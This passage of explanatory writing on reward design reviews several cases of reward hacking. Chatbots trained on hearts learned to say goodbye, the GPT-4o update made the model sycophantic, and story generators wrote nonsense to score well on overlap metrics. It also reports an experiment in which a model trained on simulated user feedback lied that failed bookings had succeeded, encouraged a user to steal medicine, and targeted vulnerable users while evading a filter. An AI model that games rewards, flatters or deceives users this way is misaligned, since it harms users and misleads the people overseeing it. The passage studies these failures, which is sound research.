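The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back, so a designer who wanted users to return would have chosen the wrong reward by measuring only conversation length. The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the second and third rows could be due to chance.

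These are relative changes, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rates. If 5% of users were still active on day 30 with the plain chatbot, an increase of 30.3% would bring that to about 6.5%. They also did not measure whether users benefited from coming back. The paper still has placeholders such as "X%" where some results should be, which suggests that nobody checked it closely.

Explicit ratings worked less well. The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84.3% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. One that predicted ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have been more useful than looking for excellent ones.

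### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues went further by training the chatbot itself. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages, but that was enough to train a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. They combined its score with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. As at Chai, the program drafted four replies and picked the best, but it then trained the chatbot on that reply. It repeated this for about 10,000 steps, with a KL penalty to limit drift.

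They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts and tested each on at least a million messages from users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

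A 28% rise took hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or 280 more per million. Han and colleagues write that training raised hearts by up to this much while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but the version with the 28% rise lost 16% of its helpfulness score and showed clear reward hacking. The version with the lower weight is better evidence for the method.

The reward model had looked excellent beforehand because its average score across ten earlier chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But none of those chatbots had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation could not show how such training would affect a chatbot. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

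### The GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of their interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or excessive agreement. A reward based on approval is an obvious possible cause, because some people approve of being told they are right.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began a two-day release of an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring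 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, on 2 May, listed several changes combined in the update, including fresher data and new ways of using feedback and users' saved memories. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The first explanation describes such votes as a regular part of OpenAI's training, so the update probably gave them more influence rather than using them for the first time.

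### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that the new model was sycophantic, that its training included the extra reward and that the tests before release had missed the problem. It was much less sure of the cause, but its "early assessment" was that each change may have played a part. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' votes had probably made the sycophancy worse. It had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

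Neither account reports a version of the update trained without the vote reward, which would have shown how much that reward mattered. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to overtraining on votes, but nothing in OpenAI's second account is that definite.

OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Changes that look beneficial separately can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and two new changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.2. The frank answer still scores 0.1 higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher with both.

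The combined model then passed most of its checks. It generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same signal that training had just rewarded, so they were poorly suited to showing that the votes were misleading.

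Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned to try some models on volunteers first. It kept using users' votes, which it still called often useful, but said it would change how it used feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI did not explain in either account how it would measure that satisfaction.

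### Simulated users who approve of bad advice

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had used simulated users to study how far a model would go for approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training, in four settings:

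| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about a personal problem | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a ticket or table | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something risky | Taking the risk, which turned out well | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

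A second language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In each round of training, Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO suits votes because it doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. The updated model then held a new set of conversations for the next round.

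Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a lottery addiction who wanted permission to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called her plan clever and told her how to keep her colleagues from noticing.

### Singling out a small minority

Not everyone with a gambling problem wants encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first setting with a mix of users, most of whom rated sound advice highly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved properly with the rest. It could tell the two groups apart because it received a short description of each user, which might mention a tendency to trust the chatbot too readily.

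These invented ratings show why it pays to treat the two groups differently:

| What the model does | Rating from the 2% | Rating from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2% | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

The policy in the last row gets the highest reward, but the average is only 0.08 higher than it is when everyone gets sound advice. A company that tracked only overall satisfaction would hardly notice the difference.

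In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the descriptions differed only in favourite colour, with no mention of gullibility, and the model still learned to encourage people who liked red. In another version, the two groups began with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It often got this wrong, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with the users who wanted them and 20% with the others.

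### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. Even without the added examples, these tests often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

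Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, was also used to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead tried to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to flag. For instance, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before replying, it nearly always used them to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

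### What simulated users can and cannot prove

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, and they set the share of such users at 2%, so the experiments can't show how many real users would behave this way. They do show that if such users exist and the model can recognize them, ordinary training on user approval can teach it to treat them differently, without anybody intending it. Similar harm emerged with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect was not limited to one small model.

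The harm was easier to learn in this setup than it would be in practice, because the booking tool always failed and the risky choices were set up to turn out well. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to measure how often it does.

Feedback was also far more plentiful than in a real service, because every simulated conversation received a rating. If 2% of a million messages came from vulnerable users and those users gave hearts at Meta's rate of 0.1%, the company would collect only about 20 hearts from them. That would make it harder for a model to learn to target these users, though a service with hundreds of millions of users would soon gather many more hearts. A direct test would mean giving real people harmful advice to see whether they liked it, which is hard to defend ethically.

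The GPT-4o episode supports part of the argument, since a model trained on user approval became sycophantic in use. But OpenAI did not report that the model singled out vulnerable users. The company also discovered the flattery within days, but might have taken much longer if only one user in fifty had received it.

### Engagement as the aim, with other rewards in training

Meta has since described a system openly meant to increase engagement but trained mainly with other rewards. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on 15 versions of a model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged each new version by how often people used it and how much they used it when they did. Seven of the eight versions released to the public improved on both measures in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% and 19.4% respectively.

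The main reward in training came from paid annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues found users' own signals too noisy to serve as the main reward, even after extensive filtering. They tried predicting hearts, votes, written feedback and whether the user would continue. They used only predicted continuation and thumbs-up, to help select replies for the model to imitate. They describe how to use such signals well in RL as an open question.

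Annotators' judgments did not prevent overfitting either. For the twelfth version, the reward model ranked the new replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal conversations, this win rate fell to 43.7%. When real users tried this version, the first engagement measure was flat, at +0.05%, and the second fell by 2.9%. The model also began using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the win rates on users' and internal conversations, as a warning.

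Their A/B tests caught this failure because they measured engagement, the actual goal, which the reward model only approximated. The same tests would not catch a model that kept people talking by flattering them. The main response measures that Nie and colleagues list include preachy tone, unnecessary refusals and positive sentiment, but not sycophancy.

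## Story plots rewarded for moving towards a given ending

A designer can reward a story generator for pleasing readers or for something a program can check, such as reaching a given ending. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018), in *Controllable Neural Story Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to write plots that end with a chosen kind of event, such as falling in love. They computed the reward from a collection of film plots, without asking readers. The network reached the ending in 94% of test stories, but only when a separate rule limited its choice of verbs in training. They published the work in 2019 as *Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping*.

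### A plot as a chain of events

Supervised models are as short-sighted in stories as they are in chat, so their plots tend to wander. Whole sentences are also hard to learn from, since most of them occur only once. Tambwekar and colleagues therefore reduced each sentence to one or more *events*, each with a subject, a verb, an object and a modifier. The modifier is any other important word, such as an indirect object. "Alexander met her" corresponds to

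(person 1, meet, female, empty).

A program replaced nouns with broader categories and each verb with its class in VerbNet, a database that groups related English verbs, which removed a lot of detail. For example, one event in a generated plot was (relative, disappearance, empty, empty), which people later wrote out as "My cousin died."

The training plots came from 42,170 film summaries. A program sorted these into 100 groups, and Tambwekar and colleagues kept one that seemed to consist of romances with soap-opera plots. This group contained about 34,000 events. The network learned to predict each event from the one before it, so it had no record of anything earlier in the story.

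The goal required only that the verb of the last event belong to a given class, regardless of which characters were involved. Tambwekar and colleagues chose the class "admire", which they took to stand for falling in love. Verbs of this class appear in about a fifth of the romances.

### Partial credit for each verb

The obvious reward is 1 for a story that ends with an admire event and 0 for any other. Tambwekar and colleagues considered this too sparse to learn from, and they do not report trying it. For this goal, though, the reward was only moderately sparse. Their supervised model already reached an admire event in 35.5% of stories, and its stories averaged 7.1 events, so roughly one event in 20 met the goal. This reward would be much less useful for a rarer ending.

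They used reward shaping instead, giving every event a reward based on its verb. If the goal is "admire", then "meet" is a promising verb because it tends to occur shortly before "admire" events in the film plots, while "leave" tends to occur further away.

The first formula measures distance:

r₁(v) = log Σ (l − d)

The sum runs over all stories in which verb v comes before the goal verb, where l is the length of the story and d is the number of events between v and the goal. If "dance" appears in four stories of 15 events each, always with 3 events between it and the goal, each story contributes 15 − 3 = 12. The sum is then 48, and r₁ is log 48, or about 3.87.

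The formula adds up values across stories instead of averaging them, so a verb's score depends on how often it appears as well as how far it is from the goal. A verb that appears 10 events from the goal in 40 such stories has a sum of 40 × 5 = 200, so it scores higher than "dance" despite being much further away.

The second formula measures how regularly the verb leads to the goal:

r₂(v) = log (k / N)

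Here N is how often v appears in all the stories, and k is how often it appears before the goal verb. If "dance" appears 10 times, 4 of them before the goal, r₂ is log 0.4, or about −0.92. The reward for the verb is the product of the two, multiplied by a normalizing constant α:

R(v) = α × r₁(v) × r₂(v)

### A problem with the sign

The fraction k/N can't be greater than 1, so r₂ is never positive. Since r₁ is normally positive, the product is zero or negative, and neither a positive nor a negative α makes the formula work as intended. Three invented verbs show why. Each appears before the goal in four stories of 15 events:

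| Verb | Events from the goal | Appearances in all stories | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ × r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | 3 | 5 | 3.87 | −0.22 | −0.86 |
| Dance | 3 | 10 | 3.87 | −0.92 | −3.55 |
| Argue | 10 | 10 | 3.00 | −0.92 | −2.75 |

"Propose" should earn the highest reward, because it is close to the goal and usually leads there, and "argue" should earn the lowest. With a positive α, "argue" earns more than "dance", so being further from the goal raises the reward. With a negative α, "dance" earns the most and "propose" the least, so leading to the goal more reliably lowers the reward.

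Tambwekar and colleagues don't discuss the sign in their paper or on the introductory page of their code, *StoryPlot RewardShaping* (2019). The rewards they quote are positive and differ as intended. "Marry" gets 0.8733 because it comes before the goal in many stories, while "risk" gets 0.1856 because it occurs right before an admire event but in only one story. Perhaps the program rescaled r₁ and r₂ to positive numbers before multiplying them. The reward would then rise with both, as the description requires.

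### Forcing the plot to advance in stages

A network rewarded for getting close to the goal might jump straight to it. To prevent this, Tambwekar and colleagues sorted the verbs into groups by reward, dividing them at natural gaps between the values. Each new verb had to come from the group one step closer to the goal than the previous verb's group. For example, if "risk", "meet" and "marry" were in three successive groups, a plot that started with "risk" would need a verb from the "meet" group before it could reach "marry".

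The network chose the other parts of the event without restrictions. It then received the reward for the verb and learned using a version of REINFORCE.

Tambwekar and colleagues compared the network with the supervised model it started from and with a version trained on the reward without the rule about groups. Each story began with an event from the test plots and stopped when it reached an admire event, when the model ended it, or after 15 lines:

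| Source of the stories | Reached the goal | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film plots kept for testing | 20.1% | 7.57 | – |
| Supervised model | 35.5% | 7.11 | 48.06 |
| Reward without groups | 15.8% | 7.32 | 5.73 |
| Reward with groups | 94.3% | 4.90 | 7.61 |

Used alone, the reward cut the supervised model's success rate at reaching the given ending by more than half. The success rate improved only when the rule about groups was added. The reward still mattered because it determined which verbs went into which group.

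The experiment did not include a supervised model, without RL, that was restricted to the next group of verbs. This comparison would have shown how much the RL training contributed. Tambwekar and colleagues describe the restriction as part of training and don't say whether it also applied when the network wrote the test stories. If it did, the restriction itself partly ensured that the stories reached the goal.

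The stories with groups were about a third shorter than the film plots, but long enough to show that the network wasn't simply jumping to the ending. Perplexity is a poor measure of control here because it was lowest for the version that reached the goal least often, and because both RL versions had trained for 200 more passes through the data than the supervised model.

### What readers noticed

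Few people could judge a list of events like these, so Tambwekar and colleagues had 26 people translate them into sentences. The researchers told them not to add details or substitute a better verb, even if doing so would improve the story. Two people translated each story and then agreed on a final version.

The study used five stories from the RL network, five from the supervised model and three film plots that had gone through the same conversion. Of 175 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, 150 passed the attention checks. Each participant read one story of each kind and rated nine statements about each story from 1 to 5.

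Readers rated the RL model's stories significantly higher than the supervised model's on two of the nine statements: that events came in a plausible order and that the story followed a single plot (both p < 0.05). Ratings did not differ significantly on the other seven, which included quality and enjoyment. Readers rated the film plots above both models' stories on plausible order, whether each sentence made sense beside its neighbours, following a single plot and quality.

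The two improvements are the ones you would hope to see from a network trained to move towards an ending. But there were only five stories of each kind, so one unusually good or bad plot could shift the average, even with 150 readers. Shorter stories also have fewer chances to wander. Tambwekar and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm quality or enjoyment, but a lack of significant differences between so few stories can't show that.

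### When shaping is safe

Extra rewards can teach a system the wrong task. Randløv and Alstrøm found in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal could end up riding in a loop to collect the same bonus repeatedly. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives the formula. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds a bonus for moving from s to s′:

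F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem says that any policy that is best with these bonuses is also best without them. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of T steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate potentials cancel, so if the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses total −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The bonuses therefore add the same amount to the return of every policy and can't change which policy is best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add that only bonuses of this form leave the best policy unchanged in every task.

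Wiewiora showed that a Q-learning system makes exactly the same updates whether it receives such bonuses or instead starts with its estimates raised by Φ. A good potential can greatly reduce the exploration needed, but a bad one can slow learning.

The reward for story verbs does not meet the condition, because it depends on the verb the network has reached, not on the change from the previous verb. A plot that alternates between "marry" and "risk" receives 0.87 + 0.19 = 1.06 in every cycle. If those rewards were potentials and γ were 1, moving from "risk" to "marry" would give a reward of about 0.69, moving back would give about −0.69, and the cycle would total zero.

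The method falls outside the theorem for two other reasons. First, Ng, Harada and Russell added bonuses to an existing reward, whereas Tambwekar and colleagues replaced the reward for the ending, and their formulas give the goal verb no special bonus. Second, the theorem concerns the return over a whole episode, but the update credited each event only with its own reward. A network trained this way earns high rewards by producing verbs that often come before an admire event, even if no such event follows.

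This may be why the reward without groups lowered the success rate, though Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the drop to the network rarely picking a verb from the next group and so usually receiving little reward. The groups have much the same effect as a potential would, because a plot that must move to the next group at every step can't loop.

### The same reward with GPT-2

A pretrained language model writes readable sentences directly, so its output doesn't have to be translated into sentences as event lists do. *Goal-Directed Story Generation* (Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied almost the same reward to GPT-2 after training it on science-fiction plots. The goal was a sentence with a verb from the class "admire" or, in a second experiment, "discover".

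They couldn't force GPT-2 to use a verb from the next group, because changing the verb in a finished sentence often produced nonsense. In training, they had it draft 20 sentences and gave the full reward to a sentence whose verb stayed in the same group or moved one group closer to the goal. A sentence that skipped ahead by three groups got a third of the reward, and one that moved backwards got none. They then updated GPT-2 using a KL penalty and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits the size of each change.

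Alabdulkarim and colleagues print the same negative product, but with a constant that must be positive. As printed, the formula would give a negative reward for a step towards the goal and zero for a step away from it. Training made GPT-2 reach the goal more often, so their program probably used positive rewards too.

Their second method left GPT-2 unchanged and used Q-learning to train another network to choose among 25 drafts of each sentence, much as CALM's proposals were filtered in text games. The network's state was a *knowledge graph*, a list of facts from the story so far, such as (scientist, works in, cavern). In training, the network usually gave priority to drafts with a verb from the next group.

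Stories could run to 15 sentences after the opening one:

| Story generator | Reached "admire" | Reached "discover" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before RL | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-2 trained on the reward | 42.0% | 33.5% |
| Selector without the graph | 72.3% | 96.2% |
| Selector with the graph | 91.7% | 98.1% |
| Selector with the graph and the trained GPT-2 | 94.7% | 98.7% |

The high rates in the last three rows are weak evidence of learning, because drafting many sentences could produce similar rates by itself. GPT-2 fails to produce an admire verb in 83.3% of 15-sentence stories. Drafting 25 sentences at each of 15 steps produces as many sentences as 25 such stories. If the drafts were independent, the chance that none contained an admire verb would be 0.833²⁵, or about 1%. A program that took the first draft with the right verb would therefore reach the goal about 99% of the time. The value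 of the selector thus depends on the quality of the plot leading to the goal.

Sixty-four people compared pairs of stories and found the order of events more plausible in the selector's stories than in the original GPT-2's, by 61% to 19% for "admire" and 45% to 23% for "discover", with the rest ties. They preferred the original model's order of events to that of a GPT-2 trained directly, by 32% to 19% for "admire" and 48% to 23% for "discover". The directly trained model was better than the original only at avoiding repetition.

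Each comparison uses only about 32 judgments. Alabdulkarim and colleagues mark them all as significant at p < 0.01, but 45% to 23% is only 14 wins to 7. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The selector's stories also averaged fewer than five sentences, so they had less room for contradictions than the original model's much longer ones.

### What a verb leaves out

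A verb class describes an ending only loosely. VerbNet's *admire-31.2* entry includes "adore" and "cherish" but also "detest", "loathe" and "believe". The University of Rochester's page for the marriage class, *marry-36.2*, lists "divorce" alongside "hug" and "kiss".

Some generated stories met their goal only because of this breadth. In Tambwekar and colleagues' example plot, a cousin dies, two people meet, an event classed as "marry" is a hug, and some characters commit a robbery. The last sentence is "They adored the party." The program counts this as a success, though nobody has fallen in love. One of the science-fiction stories with the goal "admire" ends with Hedgwick believing that Blake will survive. Another ends, "Alex does not believe her and Cameron does not believe her." The check ignores the word "not", so these denials also count as success.

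Some of this would be easy to fix, since events already have a subject and an object and a designer could require that one particular character admire another. But fewer film plots would contain that exact ending, leaving less data for estimating which verbs lead to it. A stricter goal also wouldn't show whether the earlier events gave the characters any reason to fall in love. The reward formulas count how often verbs occur together in other stories, so "meet" earns the same amount whether the lovers meet or two minor characters do.

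## Stories for photographs rewarded by overlap with reference texts

A reward based on verbs ignores most of a story, but a program can compare every word of a generated story with stories people have written for the same task. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried four such comparisons as rewards for a network that wrote stories about photographs. With two of them, the network learned to write nonsense that scored higher than its sensible stories had. The researchers then trained a second network to supply the reward, using human stories as examples.

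### Five photographs and a story

The network receives five photographs from an album, in order, and writes a short story about them, usually with one sentence per photograph. Wang and colleagues used VIST, a dataset of 10,117 Flickr albums. People wrote five stories for each album. The stories average about 58 words, according to *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024).

A caption describes what a photograph shows, but a story adds feelings and events. In one album, two children with backpacks sit on a porch. One person wrote about a brother and sister excited about their first day of school, and another about siblings making up after refusing to talk. Both stories suit the photographs but share few words, so a good generated story may share few words with either.

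### Scoring a sentence by overlap

The four metrics measure overlap differently:

- BLEU counts matching word sequences, and BLEU-4 combines the results for sequences of one, two, three and four words.
- METEOR matches mostly single words and deducts points if they come in a different order.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.
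- CIDEr measures how similar a text is to most of the references.

Suppose the reference is "The boy and the girl were happy to be at the beach." Here are the scores for two possible sentences, counting only exact matches:

| Generated sentence | Words found in the reference | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| "Children played in the sand." | 1 of 5 | 0.02 |
| "The, and it were to be the." | 6 of 7 | 0.14 |

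The nonsense sentence comes from a story in the experiment. Its METEOR score here follows the formula that Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, give for English. Content words such as "beach" have a weight of 0.75, and function words such as "the" have a weight of 0.25. Precision P is the weighted share of the generated sentence that matches, and recall R is the weighted share of the reference that it covers:

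P = (6 × 0.25) / (7 × 0.25) ≈ 0.86

R = (6 × 0.25) / (4 × 0.75 + 8 × 0.25) = 0.30

F = P × R / (0.85P + 0.15R) ≈ 0.33

The six matching words form five pieces, because only "to" and "be" are adjacent in both sentences. The deduction for word order is 0.6 × (5/6)^0.2, or about 0.58, so the score is 0.33 × (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.14.

### Training on each metric

Wang and colleagues trained the network by policy gradient with each metric as the reward. The table gives average scores on the test albums, multiplied by 100:

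| Reward | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, supervised model | 62.3 | 13.7 | 34.8 | 29.7 | 8.7 |
| BLEU | 62.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 8.9 |
| METEOR | 68.1 | 6.8 | 40.2 | 30.0 | 1.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 58.1 | 0 | 27.0 | 33.8 | 0 |
| CIDEr | 61.9 | 13.8 | 34.9 | 29.7 | 8.1 |

Training with METEOR as the reward raised the METEOR score by more than five points, but it halved BLEU-4 and reduced CIDEr to almost zero. One of the resulting stories began, "We had a great time to have a lot of the." Wang and colleagues quote a METEOR score of 40.2 with this story, but that is the average for all the test stories, so this one may have scored differently.

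METEOR gives function words less weight than content words, but they are much easier to match. Suppose "beach" appears in 5% of human stories and "the" in all of them. Writing "beach" then adds an average matched weight of 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, compared with 0.25 for "the". METEOR also deducts little for bad word order. By the formula above, scrambling ten matching words so that no two stay together lowers the score by only about 36%.

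The network trained on ROUGE-L repeated "we the was a . and to the ." over and over. Human stories contain many of these words in the same order, with other words in between, and ROUGE-L ignores the gaps.

BLEU and CIDEr had the opposite problem because they gave many sensible stories almost no reward. One generated story described a delicious meal at a restaurant, while the human writer praised a table of healthy food. The two stories shared no three-word sequence, so the generated one scored zero on BLEU-3. BLEU multiplies its results for the different sequence lengths, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Training on CIDEr even lowered the average CIDEr score, from 8.7 to 8.1.

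Researchers had already used overlap as a reward in translation, as in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), and in summarization. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) reports that training on ROUGE-L alone raised ROUGE-L scores but lowered human ratings of readability from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. Combining the ROUGE-L reward with supervised training raised readability to 7.04. Overlap metrics suit translation better than storytelling, because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than a photo album has acceptable stories.

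### Learning the reward from human stories

Wang and colleagues' alternative, adversarial reward learning (AREL), trains a reward model and a story generator in turn. The generator starts as the supervised model. The reward model scores each of a story's five sentences separately, based on the sentence's photograph and patterns of two to four words in the sentence. Wang and colleagues limited the scores to between −1 and 1 because training was unstable without limits.

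The rewards R define a probability for every possible story W:

p(W) = exp(R(W)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(R) over all stories, again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A story with a reward of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely as one with a reward of 0. With the ideal reward, each story's probability would equal the probability that a person would write it.

The two models pull the following difference in opposite directions:

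KL(human stories‖p) − KL(generated stories‖p)

The reward model tries to make it small, by bringing p closer to the human stories and moving it away from the generated ones. No program could add up exp(R) over every possible story, but log Z appears in both terms and cancels. The update therefore only has to raise the rewards of sampled human stories and lower those of generated ones. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but the trained model gave human stories higher rewards on average, so this is probably a misprint.)

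Suppose "a lot of people" appears in 30% of generated stories and 10% of human ones. The reward model lowers its score for the phrase, and the generator learns to use it less. Once the phrase appears in only 10% of generated stories, the rates match and the score stops changing. Nonsense made of function words loses reward in the same way because it never appears in human stories.

The generator tries to make the difference large by bringing its own stories closer to p. It learns by REINFORCE, with the credit

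R(W) − log π(W) − b

where b is the baseline. The middle term favours variety, as the − log q term did for the chatbots of Jaques and colleagues.

A year earlier, Li and colleagues had used a classifier's estimated probability as the reward for a chat model. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard adversarial model of that general kind for comparison.

### A difference that METEOR missed

Wang and colleagues showed workers on Mechanical Turk a human story beside a generated one and asked them to pick the human story. The comparison used 150 albums, with five workers for each, and did not include the networks trained on METEOR and ROUGE-L.

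| Training | METEOR | CIDEr | Workers who took its story for the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.8 | 8.7 | 22.4% |
| BLEU reward | 34.6 | 8.9 | 23.4% |
| CIDEr reward | 34.9 | 8.1 | 13.8% |
| Standard adversarial | 35.0 | 9.0 | 34.3% |
| AREL | 35.0 | 9.4 | 38.4% |

AREL scored only 0.2 higher than the supervised model on METEOR and 0.2 lower on ROUGE-L, but people mistook its stories for human ones far more often. Wang and colleagues say AREL fooled nearly half of the workers, but their figure of 45.8% includes the 7.4% who were unsure.

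In direct comparisons, people judged AREL's stories more relevant to the photographs than the supervised model's by 61.7% to 25.1%, and more expressive by 66.1% to 18.8%. AREL's lead over the standard adversarial model was smaller, at 52.9% to 35.8% for relevance. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning the reward, rather than from AREL's particular way of learning it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the metrics correlate poorly with human judgment. This is true of BLEU-3 and CIDEr scores for individual stories, but the average CIDEr scores put all five models in the same order as the workers did. With only five models, that match could be partly luck. The nonsense written by models rewarded with METEOR or ROUGE-L also got low CIDEr scores. A metric can thus be useful for checking a model trained on something else, even if it makes a poor reward.

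The stories AREL generated still differed from human ones. Males appeared about twice as often as females in the training stories but 3.4 times as often in the generated ones, which also overrepresented parties. A reward that compares generated and human stories should in principle correct this, but the reward model received only one sentence at a time. The program also wrote the test stories by searching for likely wording, which tends to favour what is already common.

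### Relevance, coherence and expressiveness

A reward model that judges sentences separately can also fail to penalize repetition. For photographs of a protest, AREL wrote four sentences in a row saying that many people were there. Each sentence could have come from a human story, so the reward model was unlikely to give any of them a low score.

In *What Makes A Good Story?*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) went back to written formulas but gave each one a specific purpose. Their system, ReCo-RL, adds up three equally weighted rewards for each sentence.

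*Relevance* is a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to the things people mention. If the human sentences for a photograph contain ten mentions of things, four of them of flags, "flags" has a frequency of 0.4. A matching word or word pair that includes "flags" then has a weight of 1 + 0.4β, where β sets the size of the bonus. The program doesn't use the photograph itself, so a visible object that nobody wrote about gets no bonus.

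*Coherence* is the probability that a sentence follows the previous one, as estimated by the language model BERT. Hu and colleagues trained BERT further on real pairs of neighbouring sentences and on pairs from different albums.

*Expressiveness* measures how little a sentence repeats earlier ones:

expressiveness = 1 − BLEU(new sentence, earlier sentences)

This BLEU score counts sequences of two to four words. A score of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.3. Unlike the repetition penalty that Li and colleagues used for chat, the formula covers every earlier sentence.

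Hu and colleagues trained the network with these rewards and supervised learning together. Three workers then compared each pair of stories, for 500 albums:

| Question | ReCo-RL against AREL | ReCo-RL against the BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant | 62.2% to 27.6% | 74.5% to 17.6% |
| More coherent | 58.7% to 31.3% | 72.3% to 18.9% |
| More expressive | 58.6% to 32.4% | 71.5% to 19.5% |

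The overlap metrics again did not reflect this difference. ReCo-RL scored 33.9 on METEOR and 12.4 on BLEU-4, compared with 35.2 and 14.4 for the network trained on BLEU. AREL scored higher than ReCo-RL on four of the five metrics, although the abstract says that ReCo-RL also did better on traditional metrics.

The workers answered questions that matched the three rewards, but they were not asked which story was better overall. ReCo-RL's story about the protest mentioned signs and flags, but its English was still clumsy: "we had a lot of people there to get a sign in the city."

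### What has replaced overlap metrics

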